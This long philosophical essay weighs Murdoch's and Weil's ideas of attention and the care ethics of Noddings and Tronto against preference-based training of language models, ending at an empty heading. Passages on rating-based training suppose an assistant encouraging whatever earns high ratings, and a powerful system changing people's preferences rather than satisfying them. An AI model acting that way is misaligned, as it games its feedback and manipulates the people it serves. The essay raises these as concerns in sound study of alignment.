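Attention is knowledge of one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* explains that in a central strand of Murdoch's thought, moral reality consists of individual other people, and each of us faces a different task with each of them. Silvia Caprioglio Panizza, in *The Ethics of Attention* (2022), contrasts this with knowledge that can stay abstract. Most Londoners, for example, know that people sleep on the streets. Daisy, who had done so for 18 months, told a journalist that the worst part was not being seen. If she was right, she needed someone to notice her, regardless of what they might have learned from it.

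Attention also changes the concepts a person uses. M stops thinking "vulgar" is the right word for D, rather than just giving her a lower score for vulgarity. Suppose Tom's sister thinks he is stubborn because he won't go to the lunch club. Later she remembers that his wife always did the talking for both of them, and begins to think he is shy. A stubborn man might need persuading, while a shy one might do better with one old friend at his own table. A large reward model can also form new categories during training, but it keeps the ones that help it predict which reply people will prefer.

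The meaning of these words depends partly on who uses them. Murdoch says we would have to know both M and D to understand fully what M means when she calls D "common". Likewise, Tom's sister may be able to tell what he means by "fine" when a stranger can't.

It takes time to know someone in this way, and Murdoch thinks the task never ends, because our concepts keep changing as we look. People understand courage differently at forty than they did at twenty. But time alone does little, since M could have known D for thirty years and kept her first opinion. Weil thought twenty minutes of fresh attention were worth more than three hours of frowning effort made out of duty.

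Finally, attention can be more or less accurate. Murdoch treats perfect understanding of another person as a limit that people can approach but never reach. The Cambridge study *Iris Murdoch* describes her idea of goodness as the ability to see people without distorting them through one's own fears, expectations or wishes. Tom's sister might fear that he is dying, expect him to cope because their father did, or want him to be well so that she can stop worrying. Any of these could stop her from seeing how he is.

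In *Moral perception and particularity*, Lawrence Blum applies the idea to situations, arguing that philosophers have concentrated so much on rules, choice and decision that they have neglected how people come to see a situation as they do. Suppose two volunteers deliver Tom's shopping, and both believe that they should help anyone who isn't eating. One sees a tidy kitchen, but the other sees that last week's eggs are still in the fridge and realises that the principle applies. A developer's instruction to look out for users' health likewise has no effect when an assistant treats Tom's message as an ordinary request for a recipe.

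### Whether M is deceiving herself

M's new opinion is suspect because all her revisions flatter D and spare M from thinking that her son made a mistake. Murdoch acknowledges that in real life it might be very hard to tell whether M was moved by justice and love or was deluding herself, and that observers might disagree. She simply asks us to imagine a case where M gets it right.

That reply is fair but limited. M can be deluded about D only if there is something about D to be wrong about, and that is all Murdoch needs to say that M might also be right. Her account also doesn't require the revised picture to be kinder. A sister who had always thought of Tom as easy-going might look again and find that he is frightened.

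Another weakness of the example is that it removes D, the one person who could have shown M that she was mistaken. Murdoch does this so that only M's own effort can explain the change, which helps her argument against Hampshire. M may still learn something by going back over her memories, as a historian can by rereading old letters, but this would be a poor way to find out what a living person needs now. Tom's sister can do better because Tom is there to contradict her.

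### Whether anything checks accuracy

Murdoch doubts that outside observers could settle whether M sees D correctly, because we would then have to ask how well the observers judge people. But she thinks that someone who also knew D, and whose way of describing people M could follow, might help M see more, as an art critic can help someone looking at the same picture. Murdoch admits that such conversations can also make things worse. If M had a friend who disliked D, the two could easily have confirmed each other's contempt.

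So the objection is strong for judgements of character. "Spontaneous" and "undignified" may describe the same behaviour, and later events may never prove either word right. Needs are easier to check, because meeting a need should make a difference to the person. Tom's sister might decide that he is shy and start inviting one old friend to supper. If he still sits in silence and leaves his food after several visits, she should think again.

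Weil told pupils to go back slowly over each exercise they had failed, without making excuses, and to trace every fault to its origin. People who look after others could benefit from reviewing their wrong guesses in the same way. Neither Weil nor Murdoch offers evidence that attentive people judge others more accurately than inattentive ones, but psychologists have since studied the question in experiments on perspective-taking.

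### Whether attention demands self-denial

Some of Weil's language would be dangerous as advice to a carer, and convenient for anyone who doesn't want carers to mention their own needs. She writes that the soul empties itself of all its own contents to receive the other person, and that putting oneself in the place of someone crushed by affliction means annihilating oneself.

Murdoch calls this process "unselfing", and Caprioglio Panizza distinguishes a moderate version from a radical one. The moderate version removes self-concern, while the radical one gives up any idea of a fixed and substantial self. M needs only the moderate version. She has to stop letting her jealousy colour what she sees, but she can keep her interests and opinions. She also has to know something about herself, since she begins by admitting that she is jealous. This seems the best reply, although Caprioglio Panizza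 acknowledges that a discipline of looking away from the self makes self-knowledge harder to explain.

A person can also see a need without undertaking to meet it. Tom's sister may realise that he would be better off with company every night and still visit only every other Thursday, because she has a life of her own.

Lesley Jamieson's *Are some mothers compulsively good?* discusses an unselfish mother of a large family, whom Murdoch mentions as someone we can easily imagine being good. This mother sees each member of the household as an individual with particular needs. Yet Murdoch denies that she "illuminates" goodness, which Jamieson finds perplexing. Jamieson considers one explanation, that the mother's goodness may not extend as far as M's, since M makes the effort for someone who isn't in her care. The mother's case suggests that a person can attend well without M's inner struggle,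 which is encouraging for ordinary carers. But it leaves open who, if anyone, attends to her, a question care ethicists have since discussed much more fully.

### Attention in a language model

In neural networks, "attention" is a calculation that weights some pieces of the input more heavily than others when the network updates its representation of each piece. Bombaerts, Delisse and Kaymak (2025) acknowledge in *Morality in AI* that this is only matrix multiplication, but still propose building something like Murdoch's attention into language models.

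Their most concrete suggestion uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. They would subtract the embedding of "noisy" from that of "gay", do the same for three more of M's word changes, and average the four results to get a "loving attention vector". Adding this vector to the embedding of any person is supposed to represent that person as seen with loving attention.

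The arithmetic shows what is missing. If x stands for Tom and y for his neighbour, then

(x + v) − (y + v) = x − y

The operation moves everyone the same distance in the same direction, so it can't show how Tom differs from his neighbour. M arrived at "spontaneous" by thinking about D, whereas the vector would apply her conclusion to people nobody had looked at. Bombaerts and colleagues report no experiments with it. They recognise that it might change only a model's style, and that it isn't clear what a loving response to a violent dictator would be.

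Later research gives the proposal mixed support. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) finds that models represent different kinds of moral content in an organised pattern that is stable in models from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. That fits the assumption that embeddings contain moral structure. However, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined the attention heads, the components that do the weighting, in 14 models. The heads that mattered for moral judgements distributed their attention in almost the same way when the prompts concerned other kinds of norm. Engineers who want to adjust only a model's moral attention may therefore find no separate part to adjust.

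Bombaerts and colleagues also suggest training a reward model on pairs of replies, one dismissive and one generous, so that it learns to score the generous one higher. But judges who had never met D couldn't tell which reply described her correctly.

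## Whether knowing a person's needs requires caring about them

Tom's sister pays attention to how he lives because she is fond of him. A pharmacist who has never met him might spot the trouble with his tablets without feeling anything for him. Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that took shape in the 1980s and drew largely on women's experience, puts relationships like the sister's at the centre of morality. Some of its leading writers also think that caring is part of how people find out what others need. If they are right, a machine that cares about nobody has a disadvantage that more data won't remove.

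### Noddings on the carer and the cared-for

In the opening chapter of her 1984 book *Caring*, the American philosopher of education Nel Noddings describes two things that happen in a person who cares. Engrossment is absorption in the other person, an effort to take in how things are for them. Motivational displacement is a shift in the carer's motivation, so that her energy starts to go towards the other person's ends as if they were her own. Neither has to be intense or constant, and someone can care for a stranger for only a few minutes.

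One of Noddings's examples is a teacher who loves mathematics and learns that a struggling pupil hates it. The teacher resolves to make him love it too, and has research to support the plan, since pupils who enjoy a subject tend to do better at it. Noddings thinks the teacher should first have wondered what it is like to hate mathematics. A teacher who started there would have to look for a reason to learn mathematics that this boy could accept, and might not find one.

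Weil asks the soul to empty itself. *Care Ethics, Caregiving and Global Caring* says that nobody can do that, but that a carer can set her own projects aside until she has heard what someone is going through.

Noddings also gives the other person a part to play. In her definition, W and X are in a caring relation if and only if

1. W cares for X, and
2. X recognises that W cares for X.

In *The caring relation in teaching*, Noddings (2012) says a pupil can recognise a teacher's care without thanking them, for example by nodding, asking another question or going back to a project with more energy. Without some response, she argues, there is no caring relation, however hard the carer has tried. She contrasts teachers in caring relations with "virtue carers", conscientious teachers who work hard to meet needs they have assumed their pupils have. People remember them for saying, "Some day you'll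 thank me for this!"

The second condition can seem unfair. If Tom's sister brought him soup every week and he was convinced that she only wanted the house, Noddings would say her caring was incomplete, though perhaps through no fault of hers. This is easier to accept as a description of their relationship than as a judgment of the sister. A carer who gets no honest response also loses one of her best ways of finding out whether she has understood.

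### Tronto's phases of care

The political scientist Joan Tronto and her colleague Berenice Fisher divided care into four phases. *The Deeply Political Act of Caring* (Tronto, 2016) links each phase to a quality that people develop by practising it.

| Phase | What it involves | Quality | In Tom's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Noticing a need | Attentiveness | His sister sees that he leaves half his dinner |
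| Caring for | Accepting responsibility for it | Responsibility | She decides not to leave it to the neighbours |
| Caregiving | Doing the work | Competence | A pharmacist reviews his tablets |
| Care-receiving | Finding out how the person responded | Responsiveness | Someone checks a month later whether he is eating |

Different people may handle different phases, and care often goes wrong between one phase and the next. Tronto's attentiveness is also closer to a skill than to a feeling. In her example, people who work in women's shelters learn what to look for and become quicker to spot victims of abuse elsewhere, even among people they have never met.

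In Tronto's last phase, someone checks the other three by looking at the situation again to see whether the need has gone, which often turns up new needs. The person cared for doesn't have to say they are pleased, since a baby or a patient in a coma can't. A nurse who turns an unconscious patient to prevent bedsores can complete all four of Tronto's phases, but she can't meet Noddings's second condition, because the patient can't recognise her care. Tronto's check is better for working out whether anyone has met a need, because whether bedsores heal doesn't depend on what the patient thinks of the nurse.

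A thumbs up is a poor substitute for that check. Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, discusses a similar measure, the satisfaction survey. She argues that satisfying customers may differ from caring for them adequately, because surveys assume a rational, independent person with enough information to choose, and people who need care may not be like that. One type of nursing survey accepts answers only from the patient, although relatives may have seen as much or more. She also argues that competition between providers can show that one is better than another, but not that either is good enough. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same limitation.

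Tronto would want Tom, his sister and the pharmacist to argue the question out, rather than leave it to experts. Professionals may have agendas of their own, and she counts it as a warning sign when an institution treats needs as fixed or excludes the people it cares for from judging what they need.

### Knowing someone by talking with them

Some philosophers of knowledge have reached a view close to Noddings's by a different argument. In their second-person accounts, people come to know one another partly by speaking to each other and getting answers, and observation alone can't replace this.

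Eleonore Stump imagines a woman called Mary who has grown up isolated from other people but has every written fact about them. When Mary first meets her mother, who loves her, she learns something that was not in those facts. Bonnie Talbert argues that knowing another person comes from repeated interaction with them. Matthew Benton holds that it requires each person to treat the other as a "you". A biographer may therefore know far more facts about a dead poet than the poet's friends did without having known the poet.

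Sanford Diehl uses this way of thinking to criticize Murdoch in *Really Looking and Being Seen* (*Philosophical Review*, 2026). Murdoch and some of her defenders treat loving attention as something one person can do alone, as M does when she silently changes her mind about her daughter-in-law. Diehl argues that this can't account for central features of love between people, using expressions of care as his test case. In his view, loving attention depends on thinking of the other person as "you", a thought that they can take up as "I". He holds that one person fully sees another, in the sense that matters for love, only if this puts the other in a position to feel seen.

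M has told D nothing, so D can't feel seen. By Diehl's standard, M therefore falls short of really seeing her. His earlier dissertation, *Transparency and Recognition* (2021), suggests that he traces the problem to the way philosophers often write, as if having a point of view made people a special kind of object that calls for special treatment, much as a beautiful painting calls for contemplation.

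Diehl seems right about love, but his condition is too strict for knowledge of needs. Tom's sister can notice that his collar has become loose and realise that he is losing weight, whether or not he feels seen. Mary wouldn't learn from her reunion with her mother that her mother was short of iron. Conversation helps most with needs that leave few outward signs, such as the need for company, though a person's answer may depend on who asks.

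Fogassy (2024), in *Is Second-Person Relatedness a Factor in the Faculty of Understanding?*, thinks a machine probably couldn't understand as well without this kind of relationship. He argues that much human understanding depends on joint attention, in which two people attend to something and are both aware of sharing it. As evidence, he points to autistic people who found joint attention difficult as children and, he says, also had trouble grasping things as a whole. He sees a similar shortfall in AI systems and thinks it partly explains why nobody had yet built one with general intelligence.

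This is weak support. Autistic people vary widely, and some describe learning to read others by consciously working out what motivates them, which would be another way to gain the same knowledge. The claim about AI relied on what systems couldn't do in 2024, and they have become much more general since.

Unlike Stump's Mary, a chat assistant can also ask Tom a question, take in his answer and change course when he says it has misunderstood. This lets the assistant correct its mistakes about him, whether or not anyone is there for Tom to call "you". A paid contractor who ranks two replies to Tom's message can't ask him anything or be corrected by him. Training can also make an assistant use this ability less, as happened when Meta trained its chatbot on users' heart reactions.

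### Does attentive knowledge need concern?

The case against machines can be put as a short argument:

1. Attentive knowledge of a person requires concern for that person.
2. A system trained on preferences has no concern for anyone.
3. So a system trained on preferences can't have attentive knowledge of anyone.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the premises.

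A patient swindler is a problem for the first view. He visits Tom every week for a year, listens closely, remembers the names of the roses and revises his opinion whenever Tom surprises him. He may know before the sister does that Tom is lonely, because he plans to exploit loneliness. If attentive knowledge requires only sustained, open regard that the other person can correct, the swindler appears to have it without caring about Tom at all.

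A care ethicist could answer that his regard isn't really open. He has no reason to notice anything that doesn't bear on the money, so he might watch Tom push his plate away every week and never wonder about the tablets. He will also stop looking once he has been paid. This is a good answer. Concern for Tom gives someone a reason to follow up anything that might be going badly for him, including things nobody thought to list in advance.

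A system trained on ratings is in some ways like the swindler, though without the malice. Ratings train it to pick up whatever predicts a thumbs up, which probably includes Tom's mood but may not include his weight, unless his weight shows in how he rates recipes.

But people with little concern for a person can still learn a great deal about that person's needs, because institutions give them other reasons to look. A doctor who isn't interested in a patient will still ask about appetite if the question is on the form. Noddings tells of a girl who read far ahead of her class during two long illnesses and was bored when she came back. Her parents asked the school to move her up a year. The staff were cordial and said "We understand", but took them for typical pushy professionals. The school psychologist then recommended the move, because the girl was large for her age, socially mature and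 had an IQ above 160.

Noddings uses the story to show how it feels when officials treat people as "cases". The story also shows that measurements can reveal a need that friendly listeners have missed. But the girl's parents had noticed the need first, and without them nobody would have asked the psychologist.

Concern can also make it harder to know what a person needs. The mathematics teacher was concerned about his pupil, and virtue carers are concerned about the people they care for. Noddings warns that carers can become so burdened that their attention turns to their own worries. In one of her examples, a son often thinks about his mother in a nursing home, but mostly about what a burden the situation is.

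Her best argument for concern may be that it affects what people are willing to say. She thinks carers are more likely to read someone's feelings accurately when they have already built trust with that person, and Tom would probably tell an old friend more than he would tell a survey. Yet he might type something to an assistant that he would never say to his sister, because she would worry. People can therefore confide in something that has no concern for them, though trust and concern often go together.

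The first premise is true if "regard" includes caring about someone, but then we learn little from it about who can find a need. It is too strong as a claim about how people learn what others need. Concern leads people to search more widely and keep searching, but rules, training and professional pride can also do this to some extent.

### Does a trained system lack concern?

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Rousse (2026) quotes the line with approval in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*. Haugeland was writing about language, and thought that only someone to whom things can matter could understand an ordinary story. Language models now follow stories, jokes and quarrels well. Either they care, or following a story that well doesn't require caring, or what they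 do isn't understanding in Haugeland's sense. If following a story doesn't require caring, knowing what a person needs might not require it either.

Many people think the facts about software settle the matter. In *With Friends Like These*, an article on AI companions, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) point out that a chatbot has no muscles to tense with fear and no pulse to quicken. They accept that software doesn't love its users, although their main argument is about something else. If concern has to be felt, and feeling requires a living body, then the second premise is true.

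A rival proposal, supported by some people who work on AI safety, makes concern much less mysterious. People constantly simulate one another. Two people carrying a table across a room can often work out without speaking who should take which end, because each can predict what the other would find convenient. The proposal is that caring consists largely of simulating another person and valuing their getting what the simulation shows they want. Tom's sister may find roses dull and still be delighted when his bloom. Language models have to simulate people to predict what they write, so on this view they already have most of what caring requires, and training might add the rest.

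Critics object that nobody has said precisely what the extra ingredient is, how to put it into a machine, or whether it would survive in situations unlike those in training. They add that it might be easier for a powerful system that valued satisfied preferences to change people's preferences than to satisfy the ones they have. Supporters reply that people usually want a say in how their own preferences change, and that a good simulation would include that wish.

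The simulation may also be of the wrong person. Noddings warns that people who try to empathise often imagine how they themselves would feel. She recommends asking others what they want, and treating them as they would want rather than as we would want in their place. Phillips-Garrett goes further in *Empathy and Loving Attention*, arguing that promoting empathy on its own may make solidarity harder to achieve between people from different backgrounds. A language model might make a similar mistake by simulating a typical widower, who may well be lonely but probably isn't taking the tablets Tom takes.

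Even with a perfect simulation, the proposal describes only valuing what someone prefers, which can differ from what they need. If Tom prefers to eat alone, a system that cared about him only in this sense would help him do so. That would not satisfy his sister, who cares about how his life goes. The proposal therefore weakens the second premise without showing that a system with this kind of concern would identify his needs.

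The training method doesn't show whether a system has concern of either kind. Training on ratings rewards replies that people approve of, and a network might learn to produce them by tracking approval, by tracking something like people's welfare, or in some other way. Behaviour would be better evidence. If an assistant kept asking about Tom's dinners even when the question lowered its ratings, it would at least be acting as a concerned person would. Training on ratings alone discourages this, so the premise is more plausible for a system with no other training than for current assistants, whose developers also train them on written principles.

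### Whether alignment is becoming more like care

In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Brian Christian (2025) sees these methods as having gradually moved closer to caregiving. When programmers wrote reward functions by hand, the human was like a manager setting incentives for a subordinate. Inverse reinforcement learning made the human more like a teacher whose apprentice learns by watching. Christian compares this with experiments by psychologist Felix Warneken, in which 18-month-olds saw an adult reaching for something or struggling with a door and helped without prompting.

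Christian describes inverse reinforcement learning as roughly second-person, because the machine takes on the goals of the person in front of it. The next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is closer to third-person, because it favours the reply that a focus group would most approve of. It can be used for many more tasks, but for Tom it is a step back, because the machine takes on the goals of contractors who don't know him instead of his own.

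Christian is frank about what is still missing. Care often means giving help that nobody asked for or demonstrated, and sometimes it means saying no. A system that inferred a compulsive gambler's goals from his behaviour would end up helping him gamble. He suggests several grounds on which a machine might refuse a request:

- other people's preferences, such as society's wish that nobody build bombs
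- what the person's future self would be grateful for
- the "higher" of two goals when they conflict
- some more objective idea of what is good for the person

Only the last clearly reaches a need that Tom neither wants to meet nor would thank anyone for meeting.

Human carers use rewards too, but Christian notes that the carer usually sets them, as a short-term tactic. Even then they can backfire. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and she began force-feeding the boy water. When an assistant learns from ratings, the person who needs care rewards the carer. The assistant could then do something similar to what the daughter did, by encouraging in people whatever leads them to give high ratings.

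The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, thinks AI researchers should learn from people who raise children. Parents give a child a protected place to work out new goals, rather than simply carrying out the child's goals or imposing their own. Good teachers and therapists do something similar for adults. Gopnik says carers extend their own interests to include those of the person they care for, unlike the parties to a bargain, who trade off their interests against each other's.

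This raises a difficulty for preference learning that better data would only partly solve. Gopnik observes that people are often bad at recognising their own goals, and admits to scrolling through bad news when she would rather be writing. A method that infers goals from behaviour can allow for such lapses if it has information about them. But a carer who helps Tom decide what his evenings are for, now that his wife is dead, is helping to create a goal that may not yet exist for the method to infer.

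Rousse makes a similar claim about values in general. He thinks people produce them by caring about things, putting their concerns into words and committing themselves without guarantees. He objects that current systems cater to people instead of caring for them, but he worries less about what machines can know than about what people will lose if they stop practising these skills. An assistant that told Tom "you are lonely" might be correct, but Rousse would prefer one that helped Tom find his own words for what was wrong, perhaps that he misses cooking for somebody.

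### Needs that can be met without attention

Even if both premises of the argument were true, a preference-trained system could still find and meet needs, because finding and meeting them doesn't always require attentive knowledge. For example, water companies protect millions of people from cholera without knowing any of them.

Some needs are different because attention is part of what the person needs. If Tom needs someone to be glad when he comes to the table, a system with no concern for him can't meet that need by itself, however early it detects the need. It might help by encouraging him to ring an old friend, or it might make his evenings just bearable enough that he doesn't.

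Lott and Hasselberger think companion apps can't take the place of a friend because a user can't care about an app for its own sake. Friends care about each other in this way and share some of their lives. Caring about something for its own sake requires being able to want it to flourish, and they think software, unlike people and other animals, has no good of its own. They conclude that the whole idea of a tool for curing loneliness is mistaken.

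The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and the roboticist Kate Darling are more hopeful. They accept that machines don't return affection but argue that one-sided attachments can still be worth having, and Darling compares them to our relationships with pets. The comparison weakens their case in one respect, because a dog can be hungry or frightened, and looking after it gives its owner something to do for another creature. An assistant could keep Tom talking through dinner, and perhaps cheer him up, but it would never need him to cook for it.

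## Why different needs can produce the same choices and ratings

Even if an assistant's goal were to make Tom's life go well, it would have to infer his needs from his choices and ratings if it had nothing else to go on. Tom chooses based on his beliefs and values, and he makes mistakes. He can rate only what he sees, and engineers may then pool his ratings with other people's. Each of these factors can result in the same record for people with different needs.

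### What Tom believes and what he values

Suppose the assistant offers to book Tom a medicine review and he declines. He values the trip itself at −1. If he thinks the review is 2% likely to improve his appetite and values a better appetite at 10, the review's net value to him is 0.02 × 10 − 1 = −0.8. If he thinks it is 90% likely to improve his appetite but values that at only 0.22, the net value is 0.90 × 0.22 − 1, also about −0.8. A reward model fitted to his refusals would give the review the same low score in both cases.

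The man who puts the chance at 2% is misinformed, while the man who says 0.22 is indifferent to food. If a pharmacist told them both that the chance was really 70%, the misinformed man would value the review at 6 and go. The indifferent man would value it at about −0.85 and still stay at home.

Economists have argued about this since 1938, when Paul Samuelson tried to base economics on choices alone, without utility, which nobody could observe. Older models started with preferences and derived choices from them. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts with choices and treats a preference ordering as only a formal way of representing them. Some defenders go further and hold that a preference in economics is just a pattern of choices.

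Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues against revealed preference theory with the case of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would predict her later choices badly. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference altogether. He thinks they were right to want testable theories but wrong to infer that those theories must never mention states of mind. The difficulty of inferring preferences from choices is clear in poker, where a player may call a large bet because she suspects a bluff or because she enjoys the risk.

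Amartya Sen argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that choices alone can't even show whether someone is being consistent. Suppose Tom declines cake when his sister offers him a plate with one slice, but takes a slice when there are two. This looks inconsistent until we learn that he thinks it's rude to take the last slice. To judge consistency, we have to consider something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

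The usual reply is to assume that people know what they are choosing between. Models of ordinary shopping make this assumption, and it is reasonable for Tom's omelette, since he has eaten hundreds of them. Johanna Thoma, one of the theory's recent defenders, suggests describing the options in more detail. Someone who drinks coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday, to stay calm for a meeting, has consistent preferences if we describe Tuesday's option as "tea before an important meeting". Similarly, we could say that Tom declined "a review he thinks is almost useless". This description would predict his refusals well as long as he kept thinking so, but it would be less useful to an assistant deciding whether to tell him the real odds.

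Even if we could separate Tom's beliefs from his values, we still wouldn't know whether he needs the review, because that depends on what it would do for him, whatever he thinks of it. Someone who knew how likely the review was to help him could judge whether he needs it without interpreting his refusal.

### What Tom wants and what he gets wrong

Both of those men acted sensibly on what they believed, but people also procrastinate, forget and misjudge. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call whatever turns a person's goals into behaviour a planner. It includes all the person's skill and all their biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both the goal and the planner. Tom's evenings allow at least four readings:

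| What Tom wants | How he goes about it | What he does at six |
|---|---|---|
| A quick meal | He picks the best option | Cooks an omelette |
| Nothing in particular | He cooks an omelette whatever he wants | Cooks an omelette |
| A slow meal with friends | He always picks the worst option | Cooks an omelette |
| A slow meal with friends | He fears he is poor company and puts off ringing anyone | Cooks an omelette |

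Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any goal fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the goal.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the goal and the planner, and find that it doesn't help. Write p for a planner, R for a goal and p(R) for the behaviour that results. Now turn the goal upside down, so that the person wants most what they wanted least, and swap in a planner −p that pursues the opposite of whatever goal it receives. The two reversals cancel:

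−p(−R) = p(R)

The reversed pair needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. An observer who relies on simplicity to choose between them therefore can't tell whether Tom wants quick meals, or wants to avoid them and always chooses what he least wants.

Tom's sister would probably favour the last row of the table, which may be the hardest of the four to write as a program because real biases are so detailed. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that captured such details would be long. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any sensible account of a person will be more complicated than the silly ones, but they offer this as a conjecture, and the argument from the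 minus signs doesn't depend on it.

Watching Tom in more situations might not help either, because the perverse Tom in the third row would always make the same choices as a Tom who chose perfectly. If Tom did always choose perfectly, an observer could learn a lot from his choices in other kitchens and towns.

People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. One good assumption can help us infer a lot from behavior. *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* describes a person who has just seen six heads in a row. He arranges to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he does the reverse. If we assume that he commits the gambler's fallacy, and so expects the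 run to end, we can infer that he prefers blueberries. Without some such assumption, we can't tell from his choices which fruit he prefers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more general assumption, resource rationality, which holds that people make fairly good use of limited time, attention and memory. It makes the perverse Tom unlikely, since finding the worst option every time takes as much thought as finding the best. It also gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. Resource rationality seems the best reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, though it explains some mistakes better than others. It explains why Tom cooks the same thing every night without thinking, but it is less clear that it explains why a grieving man doesn't ring his friends.

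### What a roughly correct model of people can recover

Engineers normally make assumptions about how people choose, such as that they are noisily rational. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible under such assumptions, even with unlimited data. Which ones remain depends on whether people demonstrate a task or compare attempts at it. How much this ambiguity matters depends on what engineers want to use the learned reward function for.

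Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that a system does no harm by using what it has learned in the setting where it learned it. They can't guarantee good results in a new setting, where actions have different consequences or future outcomes count for more or less. This is a problem for learning what Tom needs, because his needs arose when his circumstances changed. A system that had learned from his evenings while his wife was alive might have served him well then, but there is no guarantee that it would have done so after she died.

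The system also needs an accurate model of the setting in which it learned. If the model predicts that ringing a friend will lead to dinner out, but the friend has moved away, the system will infer from Tom's not ringing that he dislikes company.

Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny error of this kind can lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards. One example is an error in the discount rate, which is how much a person values tomorrow compared with today. Suppose Tom values tomorrow at 90% of today, and a reward function gives him 900 for arriving at a lunch club and subtracts 1,000 when he leaves the next day. On the day he arrives, the later penalty counts as 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the two cancel and he behaves as if neither existed. But for someone who values tomorrow at 91%, the penalty counts as 910 and the visit has a net value of −10. If the differences between Tom's dinners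 are worth about 1, that error is about ten times larger than they are.

Those numbers are implausible for a lunch club, which illustrates the main weakness of such results. They describe the worst reward function that fits the data, but a learning algorithm may rarely pick one so odd. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, but find that most of their analysis still holds when they account for which reward functions an algorithm tends to pick. They also find that the noisily rational models are robust to several other kinds of error. An experimental study by Chan and colleagues, which they cite, found that wrong models of behaviour can produce large errors in practice, and that better models reduce them.

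### When a few people need what most people dislike

Developers rarely train on only one person's ratings. Suppose 100 people try an assistant that asks whether they have been eating less lately. The question leaves 90 of them worse off by 1 unit, because it is a nuisance. The other ten are better off by 20 units, because it leads them to sort out a problem like Tom's. Asking therefore makes people better off by an average of (10 × 20 − 90 × 1) / 100 = 1.1 units. But if each person votes for the version they prefer, 90 choose the one that doesn't ask, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives that version a reward about 2.2 higher.

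If the ten instead gain only 5 each, asking leaves people worse off by 0.4 on average, but every vote stays the same. A method that uses only the votes must therefore get one of the two cases wrong.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a general version of this. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's ratings but is missing from a reward model's data, such as who the rater is. In their example, a company asks users of a college admissions chatbot whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little time but leaves poorer students without advice they rely on.

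They also show that standard preference learning ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. The score reflects how many options a person ranks below a reply, but not how much better the reply is than those options. The overall ranking can be wrong even when most raters favour the better reply in every pair.

Pooling puts replies in the right order if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every reply. That might be roughly true of tastes in tone, but it isn't true when a reply asks a question that mildly annoys nearly everyone and greatly helps a few.

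One remedy is to ask people how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone will prefer a reply without an obvious spelling mistake, and the same is true of one without dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry formula treats the two improvements as equally large. They had five raters state how much they would pay to get the better of two replies, for more than 25,000 pairs. Stating an amount took only 6% to 10% longer than choosing a reply.

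In one test, raters compared two models that differed on three prompts. Training on the payments picked the model that the rater preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain choices. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a full chatbot, training on the payments improved its results on pairs where one reply was better in substance, but worsened them on pairs that differed in style. Neither version favoured the preferred reply in much more than half of all test pairs, so the chatbot result is weaker evidence.

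The payments solve less of Tom's problem than they seem to. Whitfill and Slocum aim to capture a single developer's preferences, and they rescale each rater's answers to have the same spread. So we can tell from their numbers that a rater cares more about medical advice than spelling, but not whether ten people's gain outweighs ninety people's annoyance. A pensioner with little money might also offer little for something he badly needs.

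A more serious problem is that people can only offer to pay for a benefit they know about. Suppose that three of the ten suspect their tablets and the other seven, like Tom, find the question fussy. The stated values now average (3 × 20 − 97 × 1) / 100 = −0.37, so even if we measured perfectly how strongly people feel, we would conclude that it is better not to ask.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. From a wide range, developers can tell that something missing from the data is dividing the raters. They tested this on a mix of comparisons, some made under instructions to prefer helpful replies and others under instructions to prefer harmless ones. On prompts written to trick chatbots, a standard reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. When the new model judged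 each reply by the bottom of its range, the figure fell to 13%, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness.

Such caution is harder to apply to the question about eating, because which option is risky depends on the zero point. Asking is risky if we measure from how people are when nobody asks, since it might annoy them. But if we measure from how they would be in good health, staying silent is risky because it leaves ten people 20 points down. Comparisons between replies don't determine the zero point, so developers would have to decide what counts as doing well enough before they could tell which option was cautious.

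### What the rater can't see

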